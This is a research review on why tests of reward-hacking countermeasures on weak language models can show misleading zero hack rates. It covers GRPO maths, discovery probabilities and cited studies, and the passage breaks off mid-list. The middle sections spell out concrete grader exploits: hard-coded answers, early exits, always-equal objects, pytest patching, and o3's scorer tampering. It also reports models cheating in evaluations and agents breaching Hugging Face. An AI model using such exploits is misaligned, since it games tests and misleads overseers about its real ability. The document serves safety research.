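# Floor effects in tests of reward hacking countermeasures on weak models

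## Reward hacking, countermeasures and the floor effect

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers have proposed many countermeasures for language models, and they often test them on small models, which cost less to train. But a model too weak to hack will not hack with or without a countermeasure, so a countermeasure that does nothing can look like a complete success.

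### How a model earns reward without doing the task

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research institute Epoch AI about how training tasks are made, describe the usual training loop. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, and makes one complete attempt, called a rollout. A grader, typically automatic, scores the rollout. On coding problems, the grader is often a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on known inputs and check the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reinforce whatever the high-scoring rollouts did.

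This loop uses tests as a proxy for whether the model solved the problem, so a model that makes the tests pass without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which the two routes are easy to separate. The model has to combine some numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, an honest answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit two files, one holding the puzzle and the other holding the test. It can write a correct expression, change the puzzle to fit an easier expression, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers record a proxy reward, which is 1 if the test passes, and a true reward, which is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. Training uses only the proxy reward and a small reward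 for correct formatting. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack.

A loophole is the flaw that makes a hack possible (in this case, write access to the test and the puzzle), and an exploit is a particular way of using it. Neither definition depends on the model's intentions. Similarly, NIST, the US standards institute, holds that when a model cheats in an evaluation, the breach of the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement's validity, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

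Loopholes also turn up in environments that were not designed to study hacking. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a model given a bug to repair in a code repository repeatedly finds the published fix and builds its patch from that. The patch passes the tests, but the developers can't tell whether the model could have worked out the repair from the bug report. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in a training environment, and one founder of a company that builds such environments said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

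### What developers do about it

A countermeasure is a change to the training, the reward, the prompt or the environment that researchers make in order to reduce reward hacking or its wider effects. The main kinds are these:

- Closing the loophole takes away the opportunity, as when the developers behind *Maco-RL* (2026) removed the repository histories and leftover code copies from which their models had been taking solutions.
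- Penalising or discarding detected hacks changes what the model learns from them: a detector flags a rollout, and the training procedure lowers its reward or leaves it out.
- Instructions in the prompt forbid the model to tamper with the tests or game the grader.
- Inoculation prompting permits or requests the hack in the training prompt, so that the model does not learn it as its default conduct, and researchers drop that prompt after training.

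Unlike the other countermeasures, inoculation prompting involves requesting the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used prompts during fine-tuning that requested code that works on the provided test cases and fails on other inputs. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without a substantial loss of the desired skills.

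None of the four countermeasures reliably eliminates reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five recent models played text games with built-in loopholes, and instructions to follow the rules reduced hacking without eliminating it. Khalifa and colleagues compared instructions, penalties, inoculation prompting and the removal of hacks from earlier training data, all on one model. Each brought the hack rate below 20%, but under the stricter of two instructions prohibiting hacks, the model stopped solving puzzles as well as hacking, and the true reward fell to zero. A low hack rate is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how well the model does the task honestly.

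### The floor

The hack rate is the share of rollouts in which the model hacks successfully. The unmitigated hack rate is that share in the same setting without the countermeasure. Any claim that a countermeasure works is a claim about the difference between the two rates.

Suppose a school wants to know whether a term of algebra lessons helped. It gives an exam to pupils who took the lessons and pupils who did not, but the exam is at university level and everybody scores zero. Even if the lessons taught a great deal, the scores would not show it. Psychologists call this a floor effect, which occurs when scores are so close to the minimum that they cannot reveal a real difference between conditions.

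In tests of countermeasures, the two groups are the treated and untreated runs, and the score is the hack rate. If neither run contains any hacks, the experiment gives no evidence for or against the countermeasure. In the school example, a row of zeros looks like failure and somebody will ask what went wrong, but zero hacks is the result the researcher hoped for. If a study reports only the treated run, readers have no reason to be suspicious of that result.

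Headroom is the distance between the unmitigated hack rate and zero, and it is the most a countermeasure can remove. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a case with some headroom. Averaged over all models and tasks, hardening the environments lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The hardening removed 5.7 of the 6.5 available percentage points, or 87.7% of the hacking. If the unmitigated rate had been 0.1%, the same hardening could have removed at most 0.1 percentage points, and detecting that would have required a much larger experiment.

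An average over models can also hide large differences in headroom. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of measurement problems in AI evaluation, cites exploit rates on a tool-use benchmark of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. A countermeasure could therefore lower the exploit rate by at most 0.6 percentage points on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 13.9 on R1-Zero.

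Low rates of hacking without countermeasures are common enough to matter. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning on their puzzles, and two learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzles even though the loophole was available. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to hack on these problems through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another, and they switched to GPT-OSS models, which do so more readily after fine-tuning on examples.

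Some countermeasures are never applied if the model doesn't hack, which is a more basic problem than being unable to measure their effect. For example, if a model never hacks during training and the detector raises no false alarms, a penalty on detected hacks is never applied, and the treated run is the same as the untreated run. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this by testing their countermeasures on the most susceptible model in their study, which hacked in over 96% of rollouts in the final evaluation after fine-tuning on data that included a few hacks.

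### Four ways to reach zero

A rate near zero can come about in several ways, and weakness of the model is only one of them. It helps to write the observed rate as a product:

observed hack rate = P(loophole open) × P(attempt, given open) × P(success, given attempt) × P(detection, given success)

P stands for probability, and each factor after the first applies only to rollouts that have passed the earlier stages. Leaving out detection gives the true hack rate. Including it gives the figure that a researcher actually writes down. (The formula assumes that the detector raises no false alarms. If it flags a share *f* of the rollouts without a successful hack, the observed rate goes up by *f* times the share of such rollouts, and a model that never hacks still gets a rate of *f*.)

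Some invented numbers show why the product matters. Set every factor to 0.8, then lower one at a time to 0.01.

| Case | Open | Attempt | Success | Detection | True hack rate | Observed hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factor near zero | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% | 41% |
| Loophole almost never open | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Model almost never tries | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
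| Model almost never succeeds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Detector misses almost every hack | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 51% | 0.5% |

The last four rows have the same observed rate, about 5 hacks in 1,000 rollouts, for different reasons. One has an environment that is hard to exploit, one has a model that rarely tries to hack, and one has a model that rarely succeeds when it tries. In the other, half of all rollouts are hacks, but the detector misses almost all of them.

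When no factor is near zero, a countermeasure that halves the number of attempts lowers the count in 1,000 rollouts from about 410 to about 205, which is easy to detect. For the model that almost never succeeds, the same countermeasure lowers the count from about 5 to between 2 and 3. Chance alone can change a count that small by as much, so researchers could not tell from this experiment whether the countermeasure had halved the rate or had no effect.

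Whether a loophole is open depends on the environment. Closing loopholes is one countermeasure, but a test of any other countermeasure has to leave the loophole open during both training and measurement. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) deliberately left the model able to rewrite the test function while they counted hacks, and they measured its honest coding skill separately, without that access.

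Whether the model attempts a hack depends mostly on its propensity, meaning whether it hacks when nobody asks it to. Instructions and inoculation prompting can change whether it makes the attempt, and so can penalties, through training. Capability also has some influence, since a model cannot try an exploit it has no idea of. The environment matters too. In most of the models and games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the hack rate rose steadily with task difficulty. Similarly, when Wu and Tang replaced hard coding problems with easier ones, one of their two models kept solving them honestly and never reached the stage of successful hacking.

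Capability matters most in determining whether an attempted hack succeeds, which also depends on how hard the environment makes the exploit. Wu and Tang's models are small, with 3 to 4 billion weights, and in roughly the first ten steps of training a large share of their rollouts tried to rewrite the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the model's own code could not pass. Counting only successful hacks at that point would have given a low rate, even though the models were attempting them often. After about step 25, the models switched to a cruder rewrite that checked nothing, and successful hacks became dominant.

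How reliably hacks are detected depends on the detector and, to some extent, on how well the model's output hides them. In Countdown-Code, detection is close to perfect because arithmetic determines the true reward. On ordinary coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues had to use another language model as a monitor, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. If researchers use the same detector to penalise hacks in training and to count them afterwards, the hacks it misses are neither penalised nor counted.

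Some studies already report parts of the product separately. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a study of agent reliability on repair tasks, gives each rollout a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A rollout that scores 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, a broad class that includes probing for solution files. One that scores 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, and an exploit that also earned the reward counts as a success. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they at least distinguish a model that tries to hack and fails from one that doesn't try.

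Khalifa and colleagues address the same difficulty through their choice of denominator. On ordinary coding problems, they divide the number of hacks by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. They explain that if the denominator included all rollouts, a model that fails every visible test would show a hacking rate of zero "despite providing no evidence of being robust". With their denominator, such a model has no rate, which is less misleading. However, their figures are not comparable with rates over all rollouts.

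Capability alone does not determine whether a model sits on the floor. NIST mentions work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend on long coding tasks, with stronger models showing smaller reward hacking gaps. But that gap is the difference between a model's scores on visible and hidden tests, and bad code widens it too. Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. A weak model can therefore score high on such a measure just by writing bad code, with no exploit for a countermeasure to prevent.

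## Which exploits need a capable model

Exploits in coding tasks range from copying an answer out of a visible file to taking control of the scoring software. A small model may be able to copy the answer but not carry out any of the harder exploits. Whether a test of a countermeasure shows a floor effect therefore depends on both the model being trained and the exploits the environment allows.

### Six exploits in rough order of difficulty

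The easiest exploit is to hard-code the visible answers. The model's program checks whether its input is one of the test inputs and, if so, returns the expected output. This doesn't alter the grading, but a pass no longer means that the program solves the problem. The model only has to know the test cases, and many environments show them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder that also held most of the test cases and the script that ran them. Even with this access, when Anthropic's Claude Code tried the exploit on problems with a clear correct answer, it hard-coded only a small part of the cases, and some of these programs failed the visible tests. Hard-coding a longer list of tests is more work but requires no new idea. In *SpecBench*, one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test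 inputs.

A program can also end early with a success code. When a program stops, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero conventionally means success. Some graders run the model's code together with the tests and check only the exit code. If the model's code stops the whole run with a zero before any test has failed, the grader records a pass. This exploit requires knowing the convention and guessing that the grader relies on it, but it takes only one line of code.

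In some environments, the grader tests the answer by calling a function by name, and the model can replace the check by defining its own function with the same name. If the grader runs the model's version, that version can approve anything. The model has to know the name and realise that its definition will take precedence. It also has to leave out any check that its own code would fail, which Wu and Tang's small models at first failed to do.

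Another exploit makes a test's comparison succeed without changing the test. A typical test compares the program's output with an expected value. In Python, the language of many of these tasks, an object can define how it is compared with other values. A model can return an object that always counts as equal, so a correct test with the correct expected value still passes. This takes some knowledge of how Python handles comparisons, and the fake object may also have to pass other checks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 returned an object that counted as equal in every comparison and had the right shape and data type to pass the scorer's other checks. Because the program skipped the calculation, it also appeared to be extremely fast.

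A model can patch the test framework to report failed tests as passed. The framework is general-purpose software that finds the tests, runs them and records the results. For example, pytest, a widely used framework, automatically loads a configuration file from the project's folder, and code in that file can turn a failure into a recorded pass. The tests still run and fail, but the grader receives only passes. This exploit requires knowledge of the particular framework, including which file it loads, when it records a result and what form the result takes.

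A small mismatch can make such an attempt fail. In another of METR's cases, o3 replaced the function that scored its solutions with one that always reported success. The scoring script was written to wait for a result, but the replacement returned one immediately, which caused an error. o3 found the cause and rewrote the replacement. A model that could not diagnose the error would have attempted the hack but received no reward for it.

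The most demanding kind of tampering takes several steps that depend on each other. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with a known correct answer and timed the run. o3's program searched through the functions that were running, found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the measured time was close to zero. To do this, a model has to understand several parts of the scoring system at once, and a mistake about any of them can ruin the result.

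Exploits with many steps can appear abruptly as models improve. Suppose an exploit has six steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The exploit then works in 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of attempts. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, the exploit works in 53% of attempts.

The order above ranks the exploits by how much they demand, which does not predict how often a model will use each one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on coding problems whose grader had three known loopholes, which allowed always-equal objects, early exits and patches to the test framework. Once the model was hacking in about 40% of rollouts, they copied it and trained each copy further with two of the three loopholes closed. Sixty steps later, the hack rate for the remaining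 exploit was 61% for always-equal objects, 54% for framework patches and 49% for early exits, which take only one line of code. However, the model was already hacking before the switch, so these figures show how readily it moved between exploits, not how hard each one is to discover from scratch.

### One exploit at six levels of concealment

Different exploits differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what keeps a model from using them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes a cleaner experiment that keeps the exploit the same and changes only how hard it is to reach. The models played Wordle, a game in which the player has a few attempts to guess a secret five-letter word. The researchers planted a file with the answer in a simulated file system, and they counted any read of that file as a hack. They used six levels of concealment:

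| Level | Where the solution file is |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the home folder, and the prompt gives its location |
| 1 | In the home folder among decoys, so the model has to list the folder's contents |
| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level |
| 4 | In a denser file system with more decoy files and folders |
| 5 | In a file system as dense as at level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

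Five models each completed 30 rollouts at every level. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5 hacked in every rollout at level 0 and in none at any higher level. The researchers left these two models out of the averaged results.

Suppose a researcher tests a worthless countermeasure, such as an extra blank line in the prompt, on Qwen at level 1. The model hacks in 0 of 30 rollouts both with and without the blank line, so the treated result looks like perfect protection only if the untreated result is ignored. The mistake would be even more convincing if the researcher took the untreated hack rate from level 0. The blank line would then seem to reduce the rate from 100% to 0%, although the difference came entirely from the location of the file. Running both conditions at level 0 would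 leave room for the rate to fall by 100 percentage points, and the blank line would presumably not lower it at all.

Qwen and Kimi seem not to have looked for the exploit in the Wordle experiment, so of the four factors that make up an observed hack rate, the one near zero was probably the attempt. Their zeros do not show that they were unable to hack. Listing a folder's contents is an elementary command, and both models did more than that in the study's main comparison. The solution file there is one folder down by default, and Qwen read it in 12% of rollouts and Kimi in 1.8%.

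The 100% at level 0 is also somewhat doubtful, because the prompt tells the model where the file is. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat.

Longer rollouts give a model more chances to find an exploit. In a separate experiment, the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept their memory of earlier games. Qwen and Kimi again never hacked, in 20 rollouts each. The other three often needed several games before their first hack, so a one-game test would have missed much of their hacking. After the first hack, they almost always hacked again.

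### Is there a capability threshold?

The idea that reward hacking begins at a certain level of capability predates current language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, give insulin and play an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, a change they call a phase transition.

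In one of the traffic tasks, the network controlled a car that was joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway, which were more numerous, did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time, since the stopped car was stuck. A countermeasure tested only on the smaller networks would have had no hack to prevent.

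Greater capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game, the reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true goal was to score points. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points.

Beigi and colleagues report similar, newer evidence for language models. They repeated their training on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, with the same environment, reward and amount of training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a hack rate of 8%, compared with 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

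The researchers also showed each model a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the real task. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it would do so. The smallest model gave clear answers to all three questions for 10% of the solutions, compared with 62% and 78% for the larger models. The smallest model seems to have lacked much of the understanding these exploits require.

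Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady rise. More training might also let a small model catch up. Size may not be the only difference, because the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model appear to come from a base model, while those for the 14-billion-parameter model match the figures for a version tuned to follow instructions.

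Other studies show that small models can learn simple exploits. Wu and Tang's models eventually learned to replace the test function. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, all learned to hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks when the prompt described three ways to do it. They also learned to hack when the prompt did not mention hacking but earlier training had included synthetic documents about the test environment. Models of this size could carry out the exploits once they had learned about them.

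Capable models may hack very little. On EvilGenie's 145 problems with a clear correct answer, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test cases in 0.7% of attempts. On nine faulty problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, it did so in 44% of attempts. So GPT-5 was able to hard-code answers but rarely did when an honest solution would pass.

Gabor and colleagues also found that hack rates fell with coding ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, although they warn that the hacking may just have moved to harder tasks. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models too. The lowest rate in its comparison was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data with an improved reward. So a strong model can also end up near the floor, because the tasks give it little reason to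 hack.

Harder tasks don't always raise the hack rate, though. They mostly did in the text games of Hack-Verifiable Environments, but Khalifa and colleagues found that every model had a lower hack rate on the harder of two sets of coding problems. They attribute this to hacks being more difficult to carry out on the harder set. The results probably differ because opening a file with the answer is no harder in a difficult game than in an easy one, while an exploit on a coding problem can get harder along with the problem.

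Training affects hacking separately from size. In Beigi and colleagues' study, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored highest of all the models on the questions about flawed solutions, at 82%, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than that of the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. The researchers suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking. The gap between two related DeepSeek models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also points to training rather than size.

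The strongest evidence against a single threshold comes from comparing several exploits across the same models. The main results of Hack-Verifiable Environments cover four kinds. A model could read a planted solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's private instructions or alter what its opponent was told. These are the hack rates of five of the twelve models:

| Model | Reads solution | Exploits bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Alters opponent's instructions |
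|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of all twelve models for exploiting bugs and the highest for altering the opponent's instructions. Gemma won the fewest games honestly, yet it exploited bugs more often than GPT-5.4. The samples are small (25 rollouts per model for the bugs), and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Even so, a countermeasure tested on Gemma could reduce the exploit rate by up to 36 percentage points with the bugs, but could not reduce it at all with the planted solutions.

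Hacking is better described as having a threshold for each model and exploit than as beginning at a certain model size. That threshold can move, since a hint in the prompt may be enough to get a model past it. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly decline to infer a general effect of scale from the hack rates of different models. They ask studies to state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

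A treatment that reduces hacking in small models can increase it in large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train a model to answer more consistently. Among models with 7 to 20 billion weights, these methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion weights, hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by 23% on average. One hypothesis is that larger models carry out hacking strategies more coherently, which makes the strategies harder to remove.

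### Exploits at the frontier

Hack rates vary widely between environments, even for a single strong model. METR found in 2025 that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it eventually hacked in every run. Overall, hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. RE-Bench's tasks are also harder, which is another possible cause. A countermeasure tested on this version of o3 with HCAST could have lowered the hack rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

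By June 2026, hacking was interfering with measurements of capability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in some intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

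The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. If they counted as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

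A model with a few billion weights would almost certainly fail at exploits of this kind, so a countermeasure that stops it from hard-coding answers may do nothing against them. These exploits can also reach well beyond the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

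## How reinforcement learning finds an exploit or misses it

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts. A model may be able to carry out an exploit and still finish training without hacking, because no rollout contained the exploit or because the exploit earned no more than honest work. Either way, the hacking rate is at the floor. How often this happens depends on the training algorithm, the number of rollouts and the difficulty of the tasks.

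### One GRPO update

Many experiments on reward hacking use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and judges each rollout against the others. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, the procedure for one problem is as follows:

1. The model produces a group of rollouts. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
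2. The grader gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around the mean. The answer is the rollout's advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

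The algorithm also limits how much one update can change the model's behaviour and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model.

Suppose the problem is hard. One of the 16 rollouts replaces the test function and earns a reward of 1, while the other 15 fail and earn 0. The mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.24. The hack's advantage is therefore

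(1 − 1/16) ÷ (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

Each failed rollout gets an advantage of −1/√15, or about −0.26. A rollout's advantage applies to all of its text, so the update makes everything in the hacking rollout more likely, including any incorrect but genuine attempt at the task that came with the hack.

Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO gives a success an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the share of rollouts that succeed. The rarer a success is, the more strongly GRPO reinforces it. When there are only two possible rewards, their size makes no difference. For example, Wu and Tang's grader gives 3.5 to a program that passes and 0.5 to one that compiles but fails, and one hack that passes alongside 15 such failures still has an advantage of √15.

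An update can be small even when one rollout has a large advantage, because no other rollout in the group has it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, a group's update is the difference between its average successful and average failed rollout, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table gives this multiplier for a group of 16.

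| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all 16 rollouts in a group fail, there is no hack to reinforce, and the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing when all 16 succeed. If 15 of those successes are honest and one is a hack, the hack has an advantage of zero because it received the same reward as the honest solutions.

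Between these extremes, honest solutions compete with the hack. Suppose seven rollouts solve the problem honestly, one hacks and eight fail. All eight successes have an advantage of 1, so the update reinforces honest solving seven times as much as the hack. If the model could not solve the problem honestly, the hack would be the only success and would have an advantage of 3.9.

Groups often produce no update because their rollouts all succeed or all fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, this happens in a group of *G* rollouts with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. Using recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that it happens in 44% of groups of eight. If every rollout in a group would otherwise fail, a single successful hack would make the group reinforce hacking.

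Variants of GRPO treat a rare hack differently. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which in effect squares the multiplier. A lone success in 16 then produces an update about 23% as large as an even split would, compared with 48% under GRPO. The difference arises because the division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, a known side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. Two studies with the same model and the same loophole could therefore get different hack rates without countermeasures just because one used Dr. GRPO.

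### The odds of finding a rare exploit

Mroueh also works out what happens to the success rate when GRPO runs for many rounds under ideal conditions. The odds of success after each round are

starting odds × exp(1 / (β√(*p*(1 − *p*) + ε)))

*p* is the success rate one round earlier, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so any success rate above zero rises above its starting value, but a rate that starts at exactly zero stays there. When hacking is the only way to earn the reward, the same formula describes the hack rate.

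By this reasoning, even an exploit that the model uses once in a million rollouts would eventually become common. But the analysis uses the exact probability of success, whereas real training uses only sampled rollouts, so an exploit that appears in none of them has no effect on the weights.

Let *p* now be the chance that one rollout contains the hack, and *N* the number of rollouts. The chance that none of them contains it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one is

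1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A realistic value for *p* is 0.09%. Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, hacked or tried to hack in that share of rollouts before any reinforcement learning, in a coding environment much like Wu and Tang's. At that rate, a training step with 256 rollouts has about a 21% chance of including at least one attempt. Over 100 steps, the expected number of attempts is about 23, and the chance of none is less than one in a billion.

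The results change quickly as exploits become rarer. The next table covers a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each (51,200 in total), the same length as Wu and Tang's runs.

| Chance per rollout | At least one in a step | At least one in the run | Expected number in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 21% | almost 100% | 46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 99% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 40% | 0.5 |
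| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 5% | 0.05 |

If the model hacks in one rollout in a million, 19 runs out of 20 would contain no hack. A researcher would need about 3 million rollouts, or nearly 12,000 steps, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Tests of countermeasures are most likely to mislead in the row for one in 100,000. Suppose for simplicity that hacking takes over in any run that contains a single hack. A researcher does one run without a countermeasure and one with a countermeasure that has no effect. The chance that hacking takes over only in the untreated run is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. About a quarter of such experiments would appear to show that a useless countermeasure had prevented reward hacking, even though the researcher measured the unmitigated hack rate. Repeating both runs several times would expose the error.

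These figures depend on *p* staying constant until the first hack, which is unlikely. Every update changes the weights, including updates that only reinforce honest solutions, which can make the exploit more or less likely. The chance of finding the exploit also differs between problems. The formula is therefore best for estimating whether an exploit is likely to appear dozens of times or not at all.

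The 0.09% also includes failed attempts, which earn no more reward than any other wrong answer. If, hypothetically, only one attempt in ten succeeded, the chance of a successful hack would be about 2.3% per step instead of 21%, and 100 steps would contain about two successful hacks instead of 23. Predicting whether training will reinforce an exploit therefore requires the rate of successful hacks.

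Finding a hack once may not be enough either. The update combines the hack's group with the groups for all the other problems in the step, and the model may not attempt the same hack again for some time. The most extensive evidence on how hacking takes hold comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which recorded 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first step in which at least half of the rollouts hack. In the environment where the model could replace the test function, the count of hacks includes failed attempts and correct solutions that come with a harmful test function.

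Some models that rarely hacked before training soon found the exploit and used it increasingly often, while others that hacked more at the start took much longer. Initial frequency also poorly predicted which exploit would become most common. In a second environment, where the prompt showed some of the tests, many rollouts passed those tests with incorrect code. Clear cases of hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

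Deng and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per problem between 16 and 64 and found that more rollouts could make hacking start earlier. Their explanation, which is consistent with the formula, is that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack that training can then reinforce. A larger group also gives a lone success a bigger advantage, which rises from 3.9 in a group of 16 to 7.9 in a group of 64.

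Chance strongly affected when hacking began, even among runs with the same set-up. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training set-ups ten times and used five of the runs to predict the median onset of hacking in the other five. The predictions were off by about 24% on average. A countermeasure that appears to delay hacking by a fifth may therefore have had no effect, even with five runs in each condition.

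Hacking may also never take hold. EleutherAI's models learned it "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

### Failed hacks, retreat and return

In Wu and Tang's experiment, models tried to hack from the first step, gave up, and later came back to it. The discovery formula is too simple to describe this pattern, because in the formula hacking either has or has not happened.

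Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They chose these models partly because they were released before reinforcement learning with automatic graders became a standard part of training, so any hacking would probably come from the experiment. The prompt contained the problem and the first line of the function to write. It contained no suggestion to change the tests, but the model could replace the test function.

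Training went through the same three phases in both models, and the pattern held across five random seeds, meaning five repeats with different random choices:

- Failed hacking (roughly steps 0 to 10). A large share of rollouts rewrote the test function, but most of these attempts failed.
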